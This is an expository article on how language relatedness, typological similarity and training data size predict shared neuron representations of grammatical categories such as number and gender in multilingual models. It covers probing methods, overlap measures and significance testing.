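# How language relatedness, typological similarity and training data predict shared grammatical representations in multilingual models

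## Grammatical categories, kinds of language similarity, and multilingual models

A multilingual language model is a single neural network trained on text in many languages. Many of these languages share grammatical categories, such as number. English, Russian and Turkish all mark plural nouns, though with different endings. The network could represent "plural" separately for each language or use one representation for all of them. Researchers find that these representations are partly shared, and more so between some pairs of languages than others. The usual proposed explanations for this difference are a recent common ancestor, similar grammatical structure, and the amount of training text in each language.

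### Grammatical categories and their labels

A grammatical category is a grammatical property that a language marks on its words, such as number, gender, tense, case or mood, and its values are the options a language distinguishes within it. Number in English has two values, singular (*dog*) and plural (*dogs*). Gender in Russian has three values, feminine (*kniga*, "book"), masculine (*stol*, "table") and neuter (*okno*, "window"). Much of the technical literature uses the term "morphosyntactic category" instead.

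Languages differ in which grammatical categories they mark. Haspelmath's *Occurrence of Nominal Plurality* surveys 291 languages for the World Atlas of Language Structures (WALS), an online atlas of how grammar varies around the world. In 133 of them, every noun must take a plural marker when the speaker means more than one. Another 28 have no plural nouns, and the rest fall somewhere between. Mandarin is in this middle group, with optional plural marking on human nouns only (Haspelmath, *Mandarin / Occurrence of Nominal Plurality*). A language without the marker can still express the meaning. In Shigatse Tibetan, *ri* can mean either "mountain" or "mountains", and speakers can add a numeral or a word like "many" to be explicit.

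Researchers can compare how a model represents grammatical number in two languages only if both languages mark it often enough to supply examples. Obligatory number marking is concentrated in western and northern Eurasia and in Africa, so the languages available for comparison are a skewed sample whichever model researchers choose.

The examples also need to include thousands of words already labelled for number or gender. Most studies take them from Universal Dependencies, an open project that annotates parts of speech, grammatical categories and sentence structure under one set of guidelines. Its data is organised into treebanks, each a collection of annotated sentences in one language. The November 2025 release has 339 treebanks in 186 languages (Universal Dependencies, *Download UD treebanks*), and the following release has 2.3 million sentences (Zeman, 2026, *Universal Dependencies 2.18*).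 *Same Neurons, Different Languages* (Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues, 2022), the 43-language study that much of the later work builds on, converted labels from an early release of Universal Dependencies into the scheme used by UniMorph, a related project that labels the forms of words.

Common guidelines do not make the labels fully comparable. Blaschke, Fedzechkina and ter Hoeve (2025), in *Analyzing the Effect of Linguistic Similarity on Cross-Lingual Transfer*, note that different groups annotated most treebanks independently, using different kinds of text. Linguists also disagree about the categories. Comrie, Dryer and colleagues, in their *Introduction* to WALS, acknowledge that some languages have case according to one chapter of the atlas and lack it according to another. If a model's representations of case appear to overlap little between two languages, differences in annotation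 may be part of the reason.

### Descent, structure and surface

Languages can resemble each other because they descend from a common ancestor. A language family contains all the known descendants of one reconstructed ancestor. Indo-European, for example, includes English, Russian and Hindi. A genus, such as Germanic, Slavic or Celtic, is a smaller group whose members are fairly obviously related even without systematic comparison. Matthew Dryer, who compiled the language list in WALS, wanted genera to be roughly comparable in age across the world and set a ceiling of 3,500 to 4,000 years since the languages split. Many genera, including Germanic and Slavic, are much younger. Dryer calls the groupings "educated guesses". Some languages have no known relatives. Basque, for example, is the only member of its genus and family.

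Languages can be similar in structure without being related. A typological feature is a structural property that linguists can use to compare any two languages, whatever their ancestry. A standard example is the order of verb and object: English puts the verb first (*killed the duckling*), while Japanese puts the object first. Shared features often come from a common ancestor, but Comrie and colleagues note that they can also come from contact between neighbouring languages or from chance. Contact is probably why Finnish, Estonian and Hungarian have relative pronouns like those of the Indo-European languages around them, although such pronouns are uncommon outside Europe. Because there are only two common orders of verb and object, many languages will share one by chance.

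A language can be structurally closer to an unrelated language than to any of its relatives. In *A Principled Framework for Evaluating on Typologically Diverse Languages*, Ploeger, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2024) compared languages using Grambank, a database of 195 grammatical features covering 2,467 language varieties. In 32% of cases, the language that matched a given language on the most features belonged to a different family. Blaschke and colleagues, who used both Grambank and a second database called lang2vec, found that very close relatives always had similar syntax, while distantly related and unrelated languages varied in how similar they were.

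The third kind of resemblance is on the surface of the text, where languages may share a script, cognates (words inherited from the same ancestral word, like English *night* and German *Nacht*), or word pieces (the fragments into which a language model splits its input). Related languages tend to resemble each other in this way because they inherit vocabulary from a common ancestor. In Blaschke and colleagues' data, scores for relatedness and similarity of basic vocabulary had a correlation of 0.87, so the two are hard to separate.

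Particular language pairs are more useful here than averages. Hindi and Urdu belong to the same genus and have very similar grammars, but Hindi uses the Devanagari script and Urdu a form of the Arabic one, so their written words have almost no characters in common. Urdu and Arabic have related scripts but no known common ancestor. Norwegian and Icelandic both come from Old West Norse, as Rakshit, Goldberg and Conklin (2026) explain in *Similarity All The Way Up*. Yet Norwegian does not have Icelandic's case system, and speakers of the two cannot understand each other. Danish comes from a different dialect, Old East Norse, but is much closer to modern Norwegian than Icelandic is. All three are Germanic, so a study that records only whether two languages are in the same genus would treat Norwegian and Icelandic as being as close as Norwegian and Danish.

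### How a multilingual model is trained

The two models in most of the early work are Google's multilingual BERT (m-BERT) and Facebook AI's XLM-R. Their training hides some of the words in ordinary text, has the network predict them from the words on either side, and adjusts the network's internal weights to reduce the error. The text has no grammatical labels or translations. m-BERT was trained on the Wikipedias of 104 languages. *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?* (Pires, Schlinger and Garrette, 2019) reports that m-BERT receives no marker of which language it is reading, and that nothing in the training explicitly pushes a sentence and its translation towards similar representations. More recent generative models predict the next piece of text instead of a hidden one, but many also learn from separate texts in each language.

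All the languages share one vocabulary of word pieces, which has about 120,000 entries in m-BERT and 250,000 in XLM-R. Some pieces appear in otherwise very different languages. *Beto, Bentz, Becas* (Wu and Dredze, 2019) gives the example of "DNA", which is a single entry in m-BERT's vocabulary and means much the same in English and Chinese text.

The network turns each word piece into a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer recalculates the vector by mixing in information from the other pieces in the sentence. After a few layers, the vector for *sheep* in "these sheep are hungry" can differ from the one in "this sheep is hungry", although the word is the same. m-BERT and the smaller version of XLM-R have 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers. The larger XLM-R has 24 layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers.

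Here, a neuron (some studies say "unit" or "dimension") is one position in that list. Because one network processes every language, position 412 is the same neuron whether the input is Russian or English. We can therefore ask whether the neurons that carry grammatical number in Russian also carry it in English. The question would be meaningless for two separately trained networks, because the order of positions in each is arbitrary.

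### Unequal training data

The amount of training text varies enormously between languages. *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) gives the figures for CC-100, the web text used to train XLM-R. A selection follows, in gibibytes (GiB, roughly a billion bytes each).

| Language | Genus | Text in CC-100 (GiB) |
|---|---|---|
| English | Germanic | 300.8 |
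| Norwegian | Germanic | 49.0 |
| Danish | Germanic | 45.6 |
| Icelandic | Germanic | 3.2 |
| Russian | Slavic | 278.0 |
| Belarusian | Slavic | 4.3 |
| Hindi | Indic | 20.2 |
| Urdu | Indic | 5.7 |
| Welsh | Celtic | 0.8 |
| Breton | Celtic | 0.1 |

XLM-R's training data has about 3,000 times as much English text as Breton. Conneau and colleagues estimate that a BERT-type model usually needs at least a few hundred mebibytes of text to learn a language, and Breton has less than that. Whatever XLM-R encodes about Breton grammar probably comes in large part from the other languages it was trained on.

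Corpus size is also only a rough measure of how much training a model gets in each language. Russian comes close to English in bytes, but in standard encodings a Cyrillic letter takes two bytes and an unaccented Latin letter takes one. Counted in word pieces, Russian has 23.4 billion and English has 55.6 billion. Conneau and colleagues also oversampled the small languages, drawing from each language in proportion to its share of the corpus raised to the power 0.3. If bytes stand in for the sentence counts they used, this reduces the 3,000-to-1 ratio between English and Breton to about 11 to 1 during training. As a result, the model trains on the same Breton sentences many more times than it would without oversampling.

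Training data volume is also confounded with descent. Each of the four Celtic languages in CC-100 has less than 1 GiB of text, so an effect of being Celtic is hard to distinguish from an effect of having a small corpus. The Germanic languages are more useful for separating the two because their corpora range in size from English down to Western Frisian, at 0.2 GiB.

### From cross-lingual transfer to shared neurons

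Researchers became interested in the internals of these models because of something odd in their behaviour. Researchers usually adapt a pre-trained model to a task by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on labelled examples. Pires and colleagues fine-tuned m-BERT to tag parts of speech in one language, then tested it in another for which it had received no labelled examples, a setup called zero-shot cross-lingual transfer. After fine-tuning on Urdu, the model tagged 91% of Hindi words correctly, even though none of the labelled words were in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. Accuracy was 87% from English to Bulgarian, which also differ in script, but only 49% from English to Japanese.

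Pires and colleagues suspected that word order affects transfer, since Bulgarian, like English, has subject–verb–object order, while Japanese puts the verb last. Across 41 languages, accuracy rose with the number of word-order features a pair shared. The averages by word order support this explanation less clearly. Models fine-tuned on a subject–verb–object language scored 82% on other languages of that type and 67% on verb-final ones, but models fine-tuned on a verb-final language scored 64% on both. One plausible reason is that 19 of the 24 subject–verb–object languages were Indo-European, whereas the ten verb-final ones came from six families. Some of the apparent effect of word order could therefore be due to language relatedness.

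Pires and colleagues tested the obvious rival explanation, surface resemblance, on the task of finding names in text, comparing m-BERT with an English-only BERT across 16 languages. The English-only model's scores fell as the proportion of shared word pieces fell, and were nearly zero between languages with different scripts. m-BERT's scores stayed between 40% and 70% even for pairs with almost no pieces in common. Wu and Dredze nonetheless found, in experiments covering 39 languages and five tasks, that shared pieces help, but K and colleagues concluded from synthetic experiments in 2020 that the effect is negligible. *Revisiting the Primacy of English in Zero-shot Cross-lingual Transfer* (2021) notes this disagreement. According to the literature review in *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (2026), Lauscher and colleagues found in 2020 that both linguistic proximity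 and the size of the pre-training corpus predict transfer.

Larger studies also find that similarity predicts transfer, but how well it does so depends on the task. Blaschke and colleagues examined transfer among 263 languages. Syntactic similarity was the best predictor for parsing (working out how the words in a sentence depend on each other), with an average correlation of 0.57, and for tagging parts of speech, at 0.37. When a simple classifier used letter sequences to sort sentences by topic, shared three-letter sequences predicted transfer better than any measure of grammar. Harmsen, Garst and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Compute Cross-Lingual Transferability Estimation Using Typological Feature Proxies*, predicted transfer among 24 languages from typological features alone. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.705 with the real values, and the features remained predictive when they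 held out whole language families or scripts. However, a comparison model without typology reached 0.62, and with so few languages they could not establish that the difference was real.

All of these measure a model's output. A model that transfers well from Urdu to Hindi could be arranged internally in several ways, including with separate mechanisms for each language and some way of mapping between them. In an early experiment on internal representations, Pires and colleagues averaged the difference between the vectors of English sentences and those of their German translations, added that average to the vector of a new English sentence, and looked for the nearest German sentence. In all but the lowest layers, it was the correct translation more than half the time. English and German thus seem to occupy separate regions with a similar layout. If the layouts matched exactly, a change from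 singular to plural would change the activations of the same neurons in both languages.

Stańczak and colleagues conjectured that a multilingual model uses the same subset of neurons for a grammatical category in different languages, even where the languages have no words in common. For two languages that both mark number, for example, they asked how many of the neurons most informative about number are the same in both. They also asked whether a common genus, similar typological features or a large amount of training text best predicts this overlap. They suspected that overlap is connected with transfer between languages, because the same properties seemed to favour both, and speculated that training a model to increase the overlap might improve its performance in languages with little text.

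## Finding the neurons that encode a category in each language

To compare how Russian and English represent number inside a model, researchers need a list of the neurons most informative about number in each language. Stańczak and colleagues produced these lists with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a grammatical value from the model's vector for a word. They then searched for the neurons that contributed most to the probe's predictions. Researchers call this intrinsic probing because it tests where in the vector the information is, as well as whether it is there.

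### From treebanks to word vectors

The study used m-BERT and the base and large versions of XLM-R. It covered the languages that all three models support and that have a treebank in Universal Dependencies 2.1. Stańczak and colleagues report 43 treebanks, but their appendix lists 42 languages, which matches the 861 language pairs they compared for part of speech. Thirty-two of the 42 languages are Indo-European, and no other family has more than two.

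They studied 14 categories, including part of speech, but coverage is very uneven. They compared 666 language pairs (from 37 languages) for number, three for polarity (whether a form is negated) and only one for possession.

The vector for each word comes from the last layer. When a word had several pieces, Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020) averaged their vectors to get one vector for the word. Much of the later work follows the setup in their paper, *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*.

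Universal Dependencies divides each treebank into training, development and test sentences, but the same words occur in all three parts. A probe could therefore score well by memorising that *dogs* is plural. To prevent this, Stańczak and colleagues divided the data again by lemma, the dictionary form of a word, so that *eat* and *ate* always fall in the same part. They also dropped any lemma with fewer than 20 occurrences in its part. A probe can still use a common ending, such as the English *-s*, so some of the neurons it relies on may reflect spelling more than grammar.

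### A probe that works with any subset of neurons

The researchers trained a separate probe for each category in each language. Each probe is a linear classifier. It multiplies the word's vector by a matrix of weights to get a score for each of the category's values, then uses the softmax function to turn the scores into probabilities. If singular scores 0 and plural scores 2, the probabilities are about 12% and 88%.

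Finding the best 50 neurons is difficult because a vector of 768 numbers has $2^{768}$ possible subsets of neurons, far too many to test. Adding one neuron at a time is simpler, but if every trial requires a new probe, selecting 50 neurons still means training more than 37,000 probes for one category in one language.

Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing*, solved this by training a single probe whose weights work reasonably well for any subset. They treat the subset $C$ as a latent variable, meaning an unobserved quantity that the model averages over:

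$$p_\theta(\pi \mid h) = \sum_{C \subseteq D} p_\theta(\pi \mid h, C)\, p(C)$$

Here $\pi$ is the grammatical value, $h$ is the word's vector, $D$ is the full set of neurons and $\theta$ is the probe's weights. To predict from a subset $C$, the method sets all neurons outside $C$ to zero and applies the linear classifier to the rest. The prior $p(C)$ is uniform, so every subset is equally likely before training.

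The sum has $2^{768}$ terms for every word, which makes it impossible to compute. The method instead maximises a quantity that is never larger than the logarithm of the sum, known as a variational lower bound. It introduces a second distribution over subsets, $q_\phi(C)$, that is easy to sample from. Multiplying and dividing each term by $q_\phi(C)$ turns the sum into an average over subsets drawn from $q_\phi$. The logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), so for each word:

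$$\log \sum_{C \subseteq D} p_\theta(\pi, C \mid h) \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{C \sim q_\phi}\big[\log p_\theta(\pi, C \mid h)\big] + H(q_\phi)$$

The first term on the right is high when $q_\phi$ gives high probability to subsets from which the probe predicts the correct value. The second term, the entropy of $q_\phi$, is high when $q_\phi$ is spread over many subsets, so it helps keep training from settling on a few too early. In *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing*, multiplying the entropy by 0.01 slightly improved the results. The bound remains valid but is looser.

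Stańczak and colleagues chose Poisson sampling for $q_\phi$, which includes or excludes each neuron independently. Neuron $i$ is included with probability $e^{\phi_i}/(1+e^{\phi_i})$, so a parameter of 0 gives it a 50% chance and a parameter of 2 gives it 88%. At each training step, the original method draws five subsets, masks the neurons outside each one and measures how well the probe predicts the labels. It then updates the probe's weights to improve the predictions, and updates $\phi$ to make the more successful subsets more likely. Because the probe is trained with some neurons masked, it learns weights that do not depend on having all of them.

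### Selecting 50 neurons and measuring overlap

Once the probe is trained, a greedy search selects the neurons. It tries each neuron alone and keeps the one that gives the highest log-likelihood, which is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the probe assigns to the correct values. It then adds the neuron that gives the highest log-likelihood together with those already selected, and repeats this step until it has 50. Unlike accuracy, log-likelihood depends on how confident the probe is, and it heavily penalises confident mistakes.

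The search is fast because it never retrains the probe, but because it is greedy and adds one neuron at a time, it can miss pairs of neurons that are uninformative separately but very informative together. Stańczak and colleagues chose 50 neurons as a compromise between a small set and a good estimate of the information in the vector. They report selecting neurons on the test data, whereas Torroba Hennigen and colleagues selected them on separate validation data and kept the test data to check the result.

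Neuron overlap is the share of one language's selected neurons that are also in the other language's list. If $C_A$ and $C_B$ are the lists for two languages and each contains $k$ neurons, then:

$$\text{overlap}(A,B) = \frac{|C_A \cap C_B|}{k}$$

Suppose the lists for grammatical number had only five neurons each: 3, 41, 200, 412 and 650 for Russian, and 12, 41, 305, 412 and 700 for English. Both lists include neurons 41 and 412, so the overlap is 2/5, or 40%. With lists of 50, ten shared neurons would be an overlap of 20%.

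This measure ignores the order of the neurons within each list and the direction in which a neuron changes. Neuron 41 counts as shared even if its activation rises for plurals in Russian and falls for plurals in English. The two languages also do not need to have the same values within the category. Each probe learns the cases of its own language, so an overlap for case between Finnish and German does not mean that any particular Finnish case corresponds to a German one.

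### Comparison with the Gaussian probe

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues had already found a way to avoid retraining. Their probe assumes that the vectors of words with a given value, such as all past-tense verbs, follow a multivariate Gaussian distribution, the many-dimensional version of a bell curve. It estimates the average vector for each value and how the neurons vary together. It then classifies a new word by how likely the word's vector is under each distribution and how common each value is. Deleting the entries for some neurons gives a probe for the rest, so training once is enough.

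They applied it to 36 languages and found that, on average, about 35 of BERT's 768 neurons were enough to capture most of the information they could extract about a category. For English tense, two neurons largely separated past from present.

A weakness of this probe is that it assumes the data have a Gaussian distribution. In fastText, an older system that assigns each word a fixed vector, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues found two dimensions that were informative about number in Portuguese but were not Gaussian. Their probe did not favour this pair, and they found it only by fitting a different distribution.

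*A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* compares the methods on 29 combinations of language and category, using m-BERT and six languages. For each combination, the researchers drew 100 random subsets of each size and measured normalised mutual information, the proportion of the uncertainty about the grammatical value that the neurons remove. A perfect score is 1. True mutual information cannot be negative, but these estimates can be if the probe makes confident mistakes. The average scores were:

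| Probe | 10 neurons | 50 neurons | 250 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent-variable, Poisson sampling | −0.18 | 0.03 | 0.53 |
| Latent-variable, conditional Poisson sampling | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.54 |
| Linear probe trained on all neurons | −0.28 | −0.18 | 0.24 |
| Gaussian | −0.15 | −1.20 | −61.70 |

The averages make the Gaussian probe look worse than it usually is, because some of its failures were enormous. With 50 neurons, the Poisson version beat it in only 49% of the experiments, and the Gaussian probe tended to be more accurate. The Poisson version's main advantage at this size is therefore its stability.

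Conditional Poisson sampling, which first draws the size of the subset and then its members, did better than plain Poisson sampling with small subsets. Stańczak and colleagues used the plain version for their larger study because it needs less computation, and wrote that it maintained performance, but it scored far lower with 50 random neurons. Both versions scored well below a probe retrained for every subset. On the six combinations where the researchers could run that comparison, the retrained probe scored 0.36 with 50 neurons, against 0.21 for conditional Poisson and 0.11 for Poisson.

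These scores measure how well a probe predicts from neurons it did not choose. They do not establish that the probe chooses the right neurons, which is its purpose, and *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* acknowledges this gap.

### Encoded information and used information

Antverg and Belinkov (2021) criticise this approach in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*. They argue that researchers confuse the quality of a probe with the quality of its ranking of neurons, and that neurons can contain information about a category without the model using it.

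They compared three ways of ranking neurons on nine languages and 13 categories, at layers 2, 7 and 12 of m-BERT and XLM-R. The first ranks neurons by the size of their weights in a linear probe, and the second is the Gaussian method. The third, which they call Probeless, uses no classifier. For number, it averages the vectors of all singular words and all plural words separately, then ranks each neuron by how much the two averages differ on it.

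Antverg and Belinkov separated the effect of the probe from that of the ranking by testing each classifier on neurons chosen by the other methods, and on random and reversed rankings. In about half of the 156 combinations of language, category and layer, one classifier did better with a random or reversed ranking than the other did with its own best ranking. Memorisation partly explains this, since the Gaussian classifier learned randomly assigned word labels more easily than the linear one did. High accuracy with the top-ranked neurons is therefore weak evidence that the ranking is good.

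They tested the second point by changing neurons and observing the model's output. For each word, they shifted the top-ranked neurons from the average for one value towards the average for another, then let the remaining layers predict a word. A change succeeded if the model produced the same lemma in a different form, such as *made* instead of *makes*. For Spanish number at the last layer of m-BERT, changing 80 neurons chosen by the Probeless ranking succeeded in 40% of predictions. The linear ranking reached 23% with 150 neurons, and the Gaussian ranking 16% with 140. English number was much harder to change, with a success rate of at most 17% across all rankings and layers in m-BERT.

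The test probably favours Probeless somewhat, because the size of each shift depends on the difference between the two averages, which Probeless also uses to rank the neurons. In XLM-R, the linear ranking did about as well as Probeless. The Gaussian ranking was generally the weakest in both models, although it had done well at prediction. Antverg and Belinkov's distinction between encoded and used information therefore still holds, despite the test's possible bias.

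The choice of ranking also strongly affects overlap between languages. Under Probeless, Spanish and French shared 70 of their top 100 neurons for grammatical number at layer 7 of m-BERT, whereas two random lists would share about 13. The Gaussian ranking produced almost no overlap.

One likely reason is redundancy. If two neurons carry nearly the same information, a greedy search will choose one and then gain little from adding the other. Small differences in the data could lead it to choose the first neuron in Spanish and the second in French, even if both encode number in both languages. Probeless scores every neuron separately and would rank both highly. The latent-variable probe also relies on a greedy search, so it may underestimate how much two languages share. Antverg and Belinkov did not test that probe, which appeared after their paper.

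Stańczak and colleagues do not respond to these objections. They mention Antverg and Belinkov only in a footnote, as smaller-scale support for the idea that languages share neurons. Splitting the data by lemma reduces memorisation, which answers part of the first objection. The second remains, because neurons can predict a category without the model using them. Researchers need interventions to test whether the model uses them, and later studies intervene on larger parts of the vector.

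In a follow-up comparison of six methods, *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023) found that the best methods agreed on more than 60% of the top neurons, which is somewhat reassuring about rankings in general. The Gaussian method agreed least with the others. Fan and colleagues also trained classifiers to identify parts of speech from just 50 of BERT's neurons. Accuracy was between 93% and 97% with neurons chosen by four of the methods, but still 86% with neurons chosen at random. When so many neurons carry some of the information, several different lists can be equally defensible, and Fan and colleagues accept that there is no single correct list.

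Antverg and Belinkov found that in XLM-R, overlaps were at or above the level expected by chance for every pair of neuron rankings they compared, including rankings for different categories. They suggest that some neurons encode several categories at once. If Russian number and English number share ten neurons in XLM-R, some of the ten might therefore also appear in a list for tense. Comparing the overlap within a category with the overlap between different categories would help show how much of the sharing is specific to one category.

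### Directions spread over many neurons

Counting neurons works best if each one has a distinct role. A model can also represent plural as a direction, meaning a particular combination of changes across many neurons. Suppose that going from singular to plural changes 100 neurons slightly, by the same amounts in Russian and English. The two languages then represent number identically, but no neuron stands out. If chance determines which 50 of the 100 rank highest in each language, the two top-50 lists will share 25 neurons on average, so the measured overlap will be only 50%.

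The measure can also overstate how similarly two languages encode a category. For example, plurals might raise neurons 41 and 412 equally in Russian, but raise 41 and lower 412 by the same amount in English. Both lists would contain both neurons, so the overlap would be complete, but the two directions would be at right angles. A linear probe fitted to Russian that gave the neurons equal weight would detect no difference between singular and plural in English.

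In theory, the individual positions in these vectors are arbitrary. One could rotate the whole space, adjust the network's weights to compensate, and get a model with the same outputs but different neuron overlaps. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, note that individual positions in real models do have special properties, contrary to this theory. They provisionally attribute this to Adam, a common training algorithm that scales its updates separately for each position. Even so, a given neuron does not necessarily stand for number or case. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) argues that there is little reason to expect meaningful features to line up with single neurons in the residual stream, the running vector that each layer updates.

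*Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) reports that information about verbs is spread across many neurons, while interjections depend on only a few. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* reports that gender information was more dispersed in Russian and Polish, which have three genders, than in Arabic and Portuguese, which have two. A fixed list of 50 neurons may therefore capture less of the relevant information for some categories and languages than for others, which could affect how much the lists for different languages overlap even if the underlying directions are equally similar.

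A transformer layer has an attention part, which mixes information between words, and a feed-forward part, which processes each word separately. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) argues that measuring the output of a whole layer obscures what each part does, so it measures neurons inside the feed-forward part and selects them with a t-test. Because these neurons are different from the vector positions that Stańczak and colleagues counted, the overlap percentages from the two kinds of study are not directly comparable.

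### The choice of layer

Stańczak and colleagues measured overlap only at the last layer. In *Probing the Emergence of Cross-lingual Alignment during LLM Training*, Wang, Minervini and Ponti (2024) applied the same kind of probe to BLOOM, a generative multilingual model, and found that the choice of layer can change the result completely. They examined seven evenly spaced layers of the smallest, 560-million-parameter version, using 11 categories and treebanks in 13 languages.

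Overlap was highest for number and gender, where it peaked at layers 13 and 17 of 25. For tense, mood and case it varied less across layers, averaging 15%, 8% and 7%. Two random lists of 50 from this model's 1,024 neurons would overlap by about 5%, so the averages for mood and case are only slightly above chance. Overlap dropped sharply at the last layer for all 11 categories, so a study of BLOOM that followed the 43-language design exactly would have found very little sharing.

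Wang and colleagues explain the drop by what each type of model learns to predict. m-BERT and XLM-R recover a word at its own position, so the last-layer vector still has to describe that word. By BLOOM's last layer, the vector for *dogs* is mainly useful for predicting the next word, and its grammatical number matters only as far as it helps with that prediction. This is plausible, but BLOOM also differs from the other two models in its training data and languages, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training objective.

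The last layer may not be the best choice for m-BERT and XLM-R either. Fan and colleagues found that its neurons are highly correlated with one another, which makes it the hardest layer to interpret, and that ranking methods are most sensitive there. Wang and colleagues used layers 13 and 17 for their remaining experiments, which tracked BLOOM's overlap through training.

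## Testing whether an overlap exceeds chance

Two lists of 50 neurons will usually share a few even if a model represents a category quite differently in the two languages. Stańczak and colleagues therefore tested whether each overlap was larger than two random lists would produce. On average, about 20% of the top 50 neurons overlapped, three to four times the level expected by chance. Most individual comparisons still failed the test, partly because it becomes stricter as the number of language pairs grows.

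### The overlap between two random lists

The null hypothesis is that the two languages' lists are independent random selections from the same set of neurons. In m-BERT and XLM-R-base, with 768 neurons, each of the 50 neurons on the English list would have a 50 in 768 chance of also being on the Russian list. The expected number of shared neurons is then:

$$50 \times \frac{50}{768} \approx 3.26$$

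Two random lists of $k$ neurons from a total of $N$ have an expected overlap of $k/N$, so chance overlap depends on the length of the lists as well as the width of the model. For lists of 50 neurons, it is 6.5% in m-BERT, which has 768 neurons, and 4.9%, or 2.44 neurons, in XLM-R-large, which has 1,024. In *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing*, Stańczak and colleagues had already run a smaller version of the test on six languages in m-BERT, using the top 30 neurons, for which chance overlap is only 3.9%. They found significant overlap for number among Russian, Polish, Portuguese, English and Arabic, and for case between Russian and Polish.

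The p-value of an overlap is the probability that two random lists would share at least that many neurons. Stańczak and colleagues estimated it with a permutation test, which amounts to drawing random lists many times and counting how often they overlap as much as the real ones. For this null hypothesis, there is also an exact formula. The probability of at least $m$ shared neurons is:

$$P(X \geq m) = \sum_{j=m}^{50} \frac{\binom{50}{j}\binom{N-50}{50-j}}{\binom{N}{50}}$$

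The denominator is the number of possible lists of 50. The numerator is the number of those lists that contain exactly $j$ of the other language's 50 neurons and take the rest from the remaining $N-50$. This is the hypergeometric distribution, which also describes drawing coloured marbles from an urn without putting them back. It gives these p-values:

| Shared neurons | 768 neurons in total | 1,024 neurons in total |
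|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.098 | 0.030 |
| 7 | 0.037 | 0.0085 |
| 8 | 0.012 | 0.0020 |
| 9 | 0.0032 | 0.00041 |
| 10 | 0.00077 | 0.000072 |
| 11 | 0.00016 | 0.000011 |
| 12 | 0.000029 | 0.0000015 |

Stańczak and colleagues used the conventional significance threshold of 0.05. At that threshold, a single pair of languages would need to share seven neurons in the smaller models, or six in XLM-R-large, for the overlap to be significant.

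The exact formula also avoids a problem with permutation tests. If $b$ out of $m$ random draws overlap at least as much as the real lists, the valid p-value is $(b+1)/(m+1)$, as Phipson and Smyth (2010) explain in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, but many researchers and software packages use $b/m$. The difference is tiny for a single test, but $b/m$ is zero whenever no random draw matches the observed overlap, and a p-value of zero remains significant after any correction for multiple testing.

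This matters for a category like number, for which Stańczak and colleagues compared 666 language pairs. After correction, the strongest pair needs a p-value of 0.000075 or less. With 1,000 random draws, the lowest valid p-value is about 0.001, so no pair could pass, however large its overlap. With the $b/m$ version, 666 independent pairs with only chance overlap in a 768-neuron model would produce at least one false positive about 29% of the time, above the intended maximum of 5%. A valid test needs at least 13,319 draws for any pair to pass. Stańczak and colleagues do not report how many they used.

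### Correcting for hundreds of comparisons

If seven shared neurons counted as significant for every language pair, about 24 of the 666 pairs compared on grammatical number would pass by chance. Stańczak and colleagues therefore used the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which limits the probability of even one false positive in a family of tests to 5%.

Holm's procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With $K$ tests, it compares the smallest with $0.05/K$, the next with $0.05/(K-1)$, and so on. It stops at the first p-value above its threshold and treats that pair and all remaining pairs as non-significant. This keeps the probability of any false positive at or below 5%, even though the tests are not independent because each language's list appears in many pairs.

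The more language pairs there are, the more neurons a pair needs to share. The category of comparison (*big*, *bigger*, *biggest*) has only ten pairs, so its first threshold is 0.005. In a model with 768 neurons, such as m-BERT, a pair needs nine shared neurons to reach it. For number, the first threshold is 0.000075 and a pair needs 12.

The thresholds also become easier to meet as more pairs pass. In XLM-R-base, nine of the ten pairs for comparison were significant. By the seventh test, the threshold had risen to 0.05/4, or 0.0125, and eight shared neurons were enough. By the tenth, seven would have been enough, so the one pair that failed must have shared at most six. For number, about 340 pairs passed in XLM-R-base, which raised the threshold to 0.000153, but 11 shared neurons were still too few because their p-value is 0.000160.

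These calculations correct for multiple comparisons separately within each category of each model. Stańczak and colleagues do not specify how they grouped the tests. If they corrected across all 3,196 comparisons in a model, the strongest pair in every category would need 13 shared neurons to be significant in the smaller models and 11 in XLM-R-large.

### How many pairs overlap significantly

The table gives the proportion of language pairs in each model that Stańczak and colleagues found to overlap significantly. The last column gives the number of neurons the strongest pair must share for its overlap to be significant, calculated from the hypergeometric formula with a separate correction for each category. The first figure in that column is for the two models with 768 neurons, and the second is for XLM-R-large.

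| Category | Language pairs | m-BERT | XLM-R-base | XLM-R-large | Neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 861 | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.70 | 12 / 11 |
| Number | 666 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 12 / 10 |
| Gender | 378 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 12 / 10 |
| Tense | 325 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 12 / 10 |
| Case | 300 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 11 / 10 |
| Person | 276 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 11 / 10 |
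| Aspect | 153 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 11 / 10 |
| Mood | 105 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 11 / 9 |
| Definiteness | 45 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 10 / 9 |
| Finiteness | 45 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 10 / 9 |
| Animacy | 28 | 0.14 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 10 / 9 |
| Comparison | 10 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 9 / 8 |
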